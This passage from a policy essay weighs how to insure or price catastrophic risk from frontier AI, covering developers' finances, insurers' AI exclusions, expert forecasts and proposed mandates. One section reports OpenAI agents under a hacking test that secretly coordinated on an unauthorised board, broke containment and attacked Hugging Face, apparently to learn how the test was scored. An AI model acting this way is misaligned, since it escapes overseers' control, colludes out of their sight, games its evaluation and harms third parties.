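Cash is far more useful to victims, but Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it holds. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company expects to pay for these from future revenue, which a catastrophe could cut off.

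In a bankruptcy, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with victims for the same money. Suppose Anthropic failed with its $131 billion intact, victims claimed $100 billion, suppliers claimed $200 billion, and neither group had priority. Each group would receive about 44 per cent of its claim, so victims would get about $44 billion, even though the company had enough cash to pay them in full. Suppliers could reduce their losses by renting the computers to someone else, unless the catastrophe had also reduced demand for AI.

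A large lawsuit can take years, and a developer may have spent its cash by the time a court rules. An asset test would have to deal with this. If regulators required a net worth of six times the possible harm, as one test for hazardous waste sites does, a developer with $131 billion and no debts could self-insure for about $22 billion. But it could pass the test and then spend the money on data centres before the next yearly check.

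### What Anthropic told investors about its insurance

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also acknowledged that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026).

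Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, because the company knows what its policies cover and what insurers have declined to sell it.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and it paid part of that from its own funds because its insurance did not cover the full amount. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. After a large accident, the holders of those promises would compete with the victims for the company's money.

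### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Trout describes three kinds of policy that most developers already have. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damaged property. Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when a faulty product or service costs a customer money, and cyber insurance might pay if an AI agent made a data breach worse. Brokers told him they expected these policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false information and copyright violations. Few of the policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

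Insurance policies offered limited cover for catastrophes even before insurers began to exclude AI. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the total an insurer pays for any single error. If a policy pays at most $5 million per claim and one flaw leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million in total. A flaw in a widely used model could therefore count as one claim, however many people it harmed.

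Insurers are now excluding AI by name from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers start from, has issued optional exclusions for generative AI. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, a trade newsletter, one form removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability cover, and another does the same for claims over finished products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion for directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to any claim arising from AI, whoever developed or used it, so a policy with that exclusion would be almost worthless to an AI developer.

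AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity have filed their own AI exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and some exclusions took effect as early as January 2026. Regulators have approved most such requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many clients' policies contain it.

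CSIS warned in September 2026 that insurers' retreat from covering AI could slow its adoption, and proposed government measures to strengthen the insurance market. The exclusions may also increase what developers have to pay, because a hospital whose own policy excludes AI has more reason to demand that the developer promise to cover its losses. If the developer agrees, risk that was spread across many hospitals' insurers moves to one company that may be unable to insure it. If the developer refuses, an injured patient may be able to recover only what the hospital itself can pay.

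### What specialist AI policies pay for

A small group of insurers and start-ups sells policies that explicitly cover AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged from public material whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it or left it unclear.

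Insurers specialise in different AI risks. Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, since 2018. Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market emphasise hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC concentrate on intellectual property and technology errors, Apollo's ibott on autonomous systems, and Coalition on deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

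These findings probably overstate the cover on sale. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in its marketing, and they acknowledge that they would have found much less cover had they used the contracts themselves. Because the results are based on marketing, they do not predict what an insurer would pay after a particular accident.

Most of the advertised cover also concerns commercial failures that affect one client at a time. In a January 2026 article, Trout, whose employer competes in this market, attributes the boom to AI vendors that need to reassure cautious business customers. A policy that pays when a chatbot invents a refund offer can help a vendor sell the chatbot, but it would not compensate people harmed by a pathogen that a model helped to design.

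Leung and colleagues identify dependence on a few developers as the one new problem for insurers. One developer's mistake could lead thousands of insured companies to file claims at once, as a flaw in Windows could under cyber insurance. Selling more policies to similar clients would only increase the possible loss.

### How much catastrophe cover developers can buy

The best public report of what cover a developer has bought is the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (October 2025). It reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon, though one person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. $300 million is about three days of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

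Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the newspaper that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. He was less worried about one very large claim than about a mistake by an AI provider that caused losses at many insured companies. Aon earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has little reason to understate how much cover insurers can provide.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover is similarly limited. The insurers who quoted him premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover expected to offer little beyond $500 million. That is the insurable layer at present, the part of a possible loss that private insurers have the capital to pay. It is 2.5 per cent of the $20 billion in Trout's test and a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors.

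AI catastrophe cover is expensive compared with other insurance. Trout assumes that American property and casualty cover costs 2 to 3 per cent of the limit on average. The $500 million liability policy for a site with one nuclear reactor costs about 0.2 per cent of its limit. AI catastrophe cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much as the nuclear policy per dollar of protection. If the quotes included no margin for uncertainty or capital, they would match an average of one full payout every 10 to 17 years.

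Large developers could easily afford these prices. Even at 10 per cent, a $500 million policy would cost only what Anthropic earned about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. But insurers offer too little cover. If a law required $20 billion of outside cover today, developers would need about 40 times as much as insurers told Trout they might sell. Unless the law allowed for this shortage, it would stop every frontier developer, however careful.

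EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Trout expects large developers to insure themselves through pure captives, which Google and Microsoft already use for other risks. He thinks smaller competitors, which are less able to pay claims themselves, would either pay very high premiums or go without cover.

### Unsettled liability and the Hugging Face case

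Insurers also do not know how much developers would legally owe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new AI safety rules, according to Eastland. On 9 October 2026, a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

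Legal experts told Eastland that existing product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak for this task. Courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be or who pays when an AI agent causes damage. The developer trains the model, but the customer gives it instructions and decides what it may access, so each can blame the other.

Uncertainty about whether courts will hold a developer liable can prevent an insurance sale even when the insurer and the developer agree about the danger. A cautious insurer will set the premium as if liability were certain, while a developer whose lawyers expect to win will think that premium far too high.

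A lawsuit over an attack by OpenAI's agents may settle part of the question. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

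California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A company is generally negligent only if it ignored a danger it should have expected. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Whatever the court decides about the July attack, developers will find it harder to argue that a similar attack in future was unforeseeable.

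The case was less than three weeks old in early December. It is simpler than many that could follow, because OpenAI built the agents and was running them itself. A victory for California would therefore do little to settle who pays when a customer or a criminal directs a developer's model to cause harm. If the state won penalties instead of compensation, OpenAI's insurers might owe nothing, because liability policies often exclude fines.

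## Whether an AI catastrophe can be given a price

Even if courts settled what developers owe, an insurer would still have to decide what to charge. Running costs aside, the premium for a rare disaster starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. The insurer adds a charge for uncertainty, in case the true chance is higher than it estimated, and a return for the investors whose capital would pay the claim.

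Suppose a $20 billion policy covers an accident with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If the insurer fears that the true chance is 0.3 per cent and charges for that, it adds $40 million a year to the premium. Somebody also has to keep $20 billion ready, and investors who could lose all of it will want a higher return than government bonds pay. If they want 5 percentage points more, the capital costs $1 billion a year, fifty times the expected loss. The insurer can charge less if the same money also backs earthquake and hurricane policies, because those disasters rarely happen in the same year.

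Insurers quoted Trout premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. These premiums may therefore consist largely of the cost of capital, in which case they are weak evidence of how likely the insurers think a catastrophe is.

### How much of the loss a policy would carry

The table shows the expected loss per year for accidents of different sizes, before any charge for uncertainty or capital. The largest size, $16 trillion, is the estimate Weil cites for COVID-19's cost to the United States.

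| Yearly chance | $1 billion loss | $20 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $2 million | $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $20 million | $1 billion | $16 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $200 million | $10 billion | $160 billion |
| Share carried by a $20 billion policy | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0.125% |

A $16 trillion accident with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $16 billion a year. An insurer whose policy is capped at $20 billion bears only $20 million of that expected cost, or 0.125 per cent, and the public bears the rest.

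The limit also weakens the reward for safety. A precaution that halved the chance of this accident would cut society's expected losses by $8 billion a year but the insurer's expected claims by only $10 million. Even a perfectly informed insurer would have little reason to offer a discount larger than that. A fall in the cost of capital could add to the discount, but only if investors believed that the precaution worked.

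### The usual tests of an insurable risk

Insurers prefer risks with many independent cases, losses they can measure, a probability they can calculate and a premium that clients can afford. Car insurance meets all four conditions. If a million drivers each have a 1 per cent chance of a crash in a year, the insurer can expect 10,000 crashes, and in about 19 years out of 20 the actual number will be within 200 of that.

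Only a few developers build frontier AI, and one flaw could lead to many claims at once, as in cyber insurance. Insurers call such losses correlated, and correlation raises the premium even if no client becomes more dangerous.

Suppose an insurer sells ten policies of $2 billion, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a full claim. Its expected claims are $200 million a year. If the accidents are independent, two or more will happen in the same year less than once in 200 years, so $2 billion of capital is enough to meet the European solvency standard. If one shared flaw would cause all ten accidents together, expected claims are still $200 million a year, but the insurer would owe $20 billion once a century on average and would need ten times as much capital. If holding capital costs 5 per cent of its value a year, that cost rises from $100 million to $1 billion, and each client's annual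 premium rises from $30 million to $120 million.

Insurers also keep much of their capital in shares and bonds. An AI catastrophe that damaged the whole economy could shrink that capital just as the claims arrived.

Some losses from an AI catastrophe would be hard to measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Courts can put a sum on a death or a ruined business, but no claims adjuster could put one on the loss of democracy. A contract could fix the payment in advance, but the sum would be arbitrary.

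Whether developers could afford the premium depends on what it covers. The $20 billion policy described above would cost about $1.06 billion a year, roughly 2 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The expected cost of the $16 trillion accident, at a 0.1 per cent chance, is $16 billion a year, or about a third of that revenue. A developer might survive that charge, but the capital for a $16 trillion policy would cost $800 billion a year at the same 5 percentage points, even if someone could put up that much.

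Private insurance against an AI catastrophe fails mainly because insurers would have to hold too much capital, not because the expected harm is too large to charge for. A government could charge developers the expected cost without keeping $16 trillion in reserve, since it can tax and borrow after a disaster.

### Fat tails

Insurers can usually estimate a risk's average cost from past claims, because no single claim adds much to the total. But when a risk is fat-tailed, the rarest and largest events account for much of the average cost. Pandemics and wars are fat-tailed, and AI accidents may be too.

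Suppose AI causes a $20 billion accident once in 100 years on average, a $1 trillion accident once in 1,000 years and a $16 trillion accident once in 10,000 years. The expected costs are $200 million, $1 billion and $1.6 billion a year, or $2.8 billion in total. The rarest accident accounts for more than half of that total. An insurer that covers up to $20 billion per accident would expect to pay about $222 million a year, or 8 per cent of the total.

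An insurer that watched this industry for 50 years would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing neither of the two larger accidents, which together make up 93 per cent of the expected cost. As in cyber insurance, years without a large loss would be weak evidence that the premium was high enough. The insurer's estimate of the expected cost would depend almost entirely on its assumptions about events it had never seen.

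### What experts and forecasters estimate

To set a premium, an insurer has to start from some estimate of the probability, and the published ones come from asking people.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, with each expert rating only the risks they had expertise in. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous answers with reasons, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and a 12 per cent chance if they added pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

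The 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher figure, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not about the danger itself. The researchers warn that the figures summarise beliefs, and that experts may have imagined different harms and safeguards. People who specialise in a danger may rate it more highly than others would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and the public's figure was 35 per cent. An accident that killed 50 people might cost far less than $1 billion,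 so these figures don't show how likely a loss of $1 trillion is.

The same survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The premium would therefore depend on a forecast of how fast AI improves as well as on the developer's conduct.

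Earlier exercises that asked about extinction produced an even wider range. In a 2023 survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the question's wording made little difference. The median was 5 per cent for most versions and 10 per cent for one.

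Who was asked made much more difference. When organisers put a similar question to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that AI researchers who answered an open question about their worries mostly named problems other than extinction.

Forecasting tournaments have produced lower figures. Hadshar describes a four-stage tournament in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had incentives to predict accurately and to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, and that they were this low partly because a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people to count.

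In a later exercise, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

### What the disagreement does to the premium

The next table converts some of these forecasts into rough yearly chances by spreading the risk evenly over each forecast's period. It also shows the expected loss on $20 billion of cover for the whole industry, assuming the event would use up the full amount.

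| Forecast | Chance over the period | Rough yearly chance | Expected loss on $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities within five years (Saeri and colleagues) | 21.5% | 4.7% | $950 million |
| A tenth of humanity killed by 2100, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 10% | 0.14% | $28 million |
| A tenth of humanity killed by 2100, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2% | 0.03% | $5 million |
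| Existential catastrophe by 2100, concerned group (Forecasting Research Institute) | 20% | 0.29% | $58 million |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, sceptical group (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.12% | 0.0016% | $0.3 million |

Much of the variation arises because the forecasters considered different events. But the concerned and sceptical groups considered the same event, and their estimates lead to expected losses that differ by a factor of almost 200.

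An insurer cannot settle this by choosing a figure in the middle, because its average claims depend on the mean of the plausible probabilities, and the highest ones dominate the mean. If it thought the sceptics were 90 per cent likely to be right and the concerned group 10 per cent likely, its expected loss would be about $6 million a year, 20 times what the sceptics' own estimate implies. Relying on one trusted expert would not help much either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

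A more serious problem for using premiums to make developers safer is that these surveys estimate the danger from AI as a whole, not the chance that a particular developer will cause a catastrophe or how much a given precaution would reduce that chance. An insurer could use them to set a rough price for the industry, but would need other evidence to give more careful developers a discount.

### A precedent from pathogen research

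Scientists have faced a similar problem with research on dangerous viruses. In 2012 several groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse could start one. The US government paused funding for such research and hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare its risks and benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

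In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed adding a price for accident risk to a research project's cost. Assessors would estimate the chance of an accident and the number of deaths it might cause, then convert the deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use when deciding how much to spend on preventing one death. The scientists who award grants would then judge, as they already do, whether the research was worth its full cost.

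The money could go to an insurer or to the state. In the first case, the law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. In the second, a public body would commission the risk assessment and laboratories would pay the resulting charge to a central authority. An earlier draft, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), suggested giving the money to the agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic.

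Neither paper calculates a price, but other researchers' estimates show how much it could vary. Selgelid (2016) reports in *Gain-of-Function Research* that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year a laboratory operates. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's precautions. He concluded that such an accident would happen once in 33 billion years.

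At an illustrative $1 million per life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures lead to a charge of between $200 million and $1.4 trillion a year for one laboratory, and no laboratory could pay even the lower amount. Fouchier's estimate leads to a charge of about $42,000 a year, which a laboratory could easily pay, even if the accident kills 1.4 billion people.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the official assessment, by Gryphon, put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. This narrowed the range, but the higher figure is still fifty times the lower one, even though virologists have better evidence than AI developers do. Virologists can divide an accident into steps, such as a worker's infection, an escape from the laboratory and the spread of the disease, and use past data for some of them.

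Farquhar and colleagues explain why insurers do not already cover virology laboratories for causing a pandemic. A pandemic could bankrupt the largest reinsurers, and a good risk model might cost more to build than insurers would earn from such a small market. They suggest that the law could limit liability and the state could pay for the models. AI developers are much richer than virology laboratories, so they could pay for modelling more easily, but there are still very few of them to share the cost.

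A central charge also has an advantage when nobody can prove who caused the harm, because it is collected in advance and does not depend on anyone winning a court case. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains, but prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and consumers paid more for food. A central charge can also cover deliberate misuse, which Gryphon thought was at least as dangerous as accidents and which would be hard to trace to a single published paper.

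Under the central charge, the assessors lose nothing if they are wrong, like officials in an approval regime, and they may come under political pressure. For the insurance version, Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, so that laboratories don't hide accidents. But the ban would also stop insurers from charging more when they learned that a laboratory was unsafe.

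The proposal also fits AI imperfectly because grant-makers are supposed to weigh the benefits of research to society, whereas an AI company mostly weighs its own profits. A company that had to pay for the full expected harm might abandon a project that mainly benefited people it could not charge.

### Why extinction is a separate problem

An insurer that promised to pay out after human extinction would never have to keep its promise. Competition would push the premium for such cover close to zero, however likely extinction was. The state cannot take over the insurer's role either, because, as Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. A premium can affect this danger only if it is a charge that developers pay beforehand. (Trout would set such a charge by surveying experts.)

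A refundable assurance bond would still have some effect, because the developer loses income while its money is on deposit. But the threat of forfeiting the deposit would add nothing, since nobody would be left to collect it.

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares starts from the principle that people should not impose risks on others that they could not pay for. He calls doing so "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". Ordinary liability insurance can cover such risks when victims survive to be compensated. If the accident would kill everyone, Soares concludes, the developer should pay each person now for putting their life at risk. He compares this with the small risk that an aircraft will crash into a house it flies over. The homeowner could in principle accept a small payment for that risk, and airlines that had to pay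 it would have more reason to build safer aircraft.

Soares offered this as a principle, not a finished policy. He doubts that governments could run such a scheme and favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

One reader of the post estimated the charge. If superforecasters are right that the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 is 0.38 per cent, and the world is worth 20 times its yearly output, the expected loss is about $7.6 trillion, or around $100 billion a year if divided into 77 yearly payments. The same method gives about $31 billion a year using the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent, and $5.2 trillion a year using the concerned group's 20 per cent. The largest developers might be able to pay $31 billion a year between them, but a yearly charge of $5.2 trillion would amount to a ban.

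### Objections to paying in advance

Several readers of Soares's post objected that a payment made before any harm is not insurance. They are right, since the scheme is closer to a tax whose proceeds go to the people at risk, but this does not make it a bad idea.

A better objection is that there is no objective probability to base the charge on. A libertarian reader added that officials would have to decide how dangerous an activity was before it had harmed anyone, and could use the same power against activities they disliked. Courts awarding damages after an accident have less freedom because they can examine what happened. Published methods and a right of appeal would limit the abuse, but somebody would still have to choose between probabilities of 0.12 and 20 per cent.

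Some people might also refuse any payment. One reader said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but that no sum would be enough if he already had $50 million. If developers needed everyone's agreement, one such person could stop them. For small risks, such as an aircraft flying overhead, governments avoid this problem by using an average value for a life instead of asking each person. This works because most people accept tiny risks for modest benefits, but it fails for a 16 per cent chance of death because the payment people demand rises much faster than the risk. If the danger from AI is that large, a price based on small risks would be far too low.

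Developers might offer to pay from the wealth that their AI would create. Another reader imagined a company that planned to keep a tenth of the universe and give humanity the rest, and that paid its premium by promising humanity another 1 per cent. The promise could nominally be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the company would hand over nothing up front and behave as before. A workable charge would have to be in money that the developer already has or can borrow. The same reader saw a problem with such a charge too, because it might stop a project with a small chance of destroying the world and a large chance of improving it enormously.

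A reader with professional experience of insurance objected that actuaries cannot assess such a risk, and that any policy's limit would be too low to be useful. He feared that a policy would create the illusion that somebody had dealt with the danger. This objection is strong against a $20 billion policy presented as protection against extinction, but weaker against a charge, which does not promise to compensate anyone.

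### Whether a rough price is better than none

The usual reply to these objections is that refusing to set a price leaves it at zero. A developer currently pays nothing for the part of a possible catastrophe that exceeds its assets and insurance, as if that harm had no chance of happening. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is better to state an estimate, even a very uncertain one, than to leave it implicit, because people can then see where they disagree and are less likely to misjudge small probabilities.

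The reply is persuasive if the charge is too low. Suppose the true expected cost of a developer's work is $16 billion a year, but the government underestimates the chance of a catastrophe tenfold and charges only $1.6 billion. A precaution that cost $500 million and halved the danger would reduce the charge by $800 million, so the developer would adopt it. With no charge, the precaution would save the developer nothing. If the government instead overestimated the chance tenfold, it would charge $160 billion and might stop work whose benefits were much greater than its risks. A government unsure of the probability therefore has reason to start with a low charge and raise it as the evidence improves.

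A low charge helps only if it falls as the developer becomes safer, so a flat charge on computing power would not be enough. Assessors would need to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk, which is harder than estimating the risk from the whole industry.

The argument is weaker for private insurance. A $20 billion policy puts a price on only 0.125 per cent of a $16 trillion loss, so it leaves the implicit price of the catastrophe almost unchanged. Weil replies that the same precautions often reduce both insurable and catastrophic losses. Protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what AI agents do could prevent either kind. He points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which weakened safeguards and a breach of containment did limited harm but could have led to something far worse.

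Security and containment measures probably reduce both ordinary losses and the risk of catastrophe. If a precaution prevents enough ordinary losses to cover its cost, the insurer will reward it with a lower premium, and the public gets the extra protection free. But a developer would have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that helped only in the worst cases, such as research into whether a model would deceive its overseers once it was powerful enough to succeed. The premium also wouldn't lead a developer to delay a very capable model that had caused no insurable losses.

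## Designs proposed for AI, tested against the evidence

A private insurer would cover only a tiny part of the cost of the worst AI disasters, so the proposed designs differ mainly in where the rest of the money would come from. Some would make insurers or rival developers contribute more. Others would charge developers in advance, sell the risk to investors, or have courts punish developers for accidents that nearly became catastrophes. Opponents would rely on existing law, or protect developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard.

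### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory. Under the version he warns against, many developers, and many businesses that use their models, would have to insure against a wide range of AI harms, with limits of about $100 million and many exclusions allowed. He expects insurers to sell these policies readily to win a share of a new market, but to spend little on studying the risks. They would almost certainly exclude biological and nuclear attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Even if the law forbade those exclusions, catastrophic risk would be a small part of a large portfolio, and an insider told Trout that the work of studying it might go to someone who was already busy.

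His preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and cover only specific catastrophic harms. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions, from an insurer that AM Best rates A or higher. Pure captives would not qualify. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on its first claim cannot wait to learn the right price from claims, so it would have to work out in advance how a disaster might happen.

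Trout expects insurers, left to themselves, to stop offering cover somewhere above $500 million, a quarter of his proposed minimum. He does not want a lack of insurance to halt AI development, so he would have the government encourage developers to set up a mutual, which could borrow their engineers and would return any surplus to them. If the developers could not agree, the government would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, which would charge more. Either way, a single insurer would cover all frontier developers, so no competitor could win their business by offering looser safety conditions.

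American nuclear insurance works much like this, though a government regulator decides which reactors may run. Trout admits that if developers are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer can keep claims down by keeping standards low, because courts tend to judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. The insurer would help the most careless developer catch up with the others but might resist research that raised the standard for all of them. Trout's design therefore works much better with strict liability.

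The $2 billion minimum is also small. It would cover about 0.01 per cent of a $16 trillion loss, and it is less than 2 per cent of the cash Anthropic reported in October 2026. The mandate would therefore add little to what a rich developer already has at stake. To make such a developer safer, it would have to rely on an outside judgement of the developer's risk and on safety conditions that applied to every competitor at once. This could plausibly work, but the good statistical evidence that insurers improve safety comes from fuel tanks, which are far easier to inspect than a developer's testing. If the insurer monitored badly, the mandate would slightly weaken a rich developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer would pay the first $2 billion of losses.

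A mutual could cover more than $2 billion, since its money would come from its members. Five developers could back a $20 billion policy by promising $4 billion each. But the more a mutual relies on such promises, the closer it comes to self-insurance, and a catastrophe that damaged the whole industry could make several members unable to pay.

Trout also considers whether insurers would lobby against wider liability once they had to pay for it. He argues that victims' lawyers push the other way, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. These points are less reassuring when an insurer's only clients, and perhaps its owners, are a handful of the world's richest companies.

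### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

Weil proposes compulsory insurance as a replacement for another kind of private oversight, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations that compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this oversight model under the name "regulatory markets". The policy analyst Dean Ball has a version that he likens to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

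Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could likewise pick the credit-rating agency most likely to approve them. Supporters point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, but Weil notes that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned. He would give the verifier's job to an insurer, which could use the same specialists.

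The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require some AI developers to hire a licensed verifier. The requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Verifiers would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

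However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a plaintiff proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A verifier that misjudged a model would risk its licence but almost none of its money, so Weil's objection applies fully.

He thinks a simple amendment could connect the bill's verifiers to insurance. The amendment would also have to rewrite the immunity clause, which covers "all claims for loss" arising from a catastrophic risk in a model the verifier assessed. An insurer acting as a verifier might try to use that clause against claims on its own policy.

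It is less clear that insurers would be stricter than hired verifiers. Cyber insurers that asked for thorough inspections lost clients to less demanding competitors, and an AI developer could shop around in the same way. A lenient insurer soon has to pay claims where accidents are common, but if a catastrophe is likely only once in a century, an underwriter could be lenient for a whole career without a loss. Weil accepts that in the most extreme cases an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Public officials could then check the assessments, but they would need expertise that the insurance model was supposed to make unnecessary.

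### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modelled on the guaranty funds of American states, through which other insurers pay the policyholders of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

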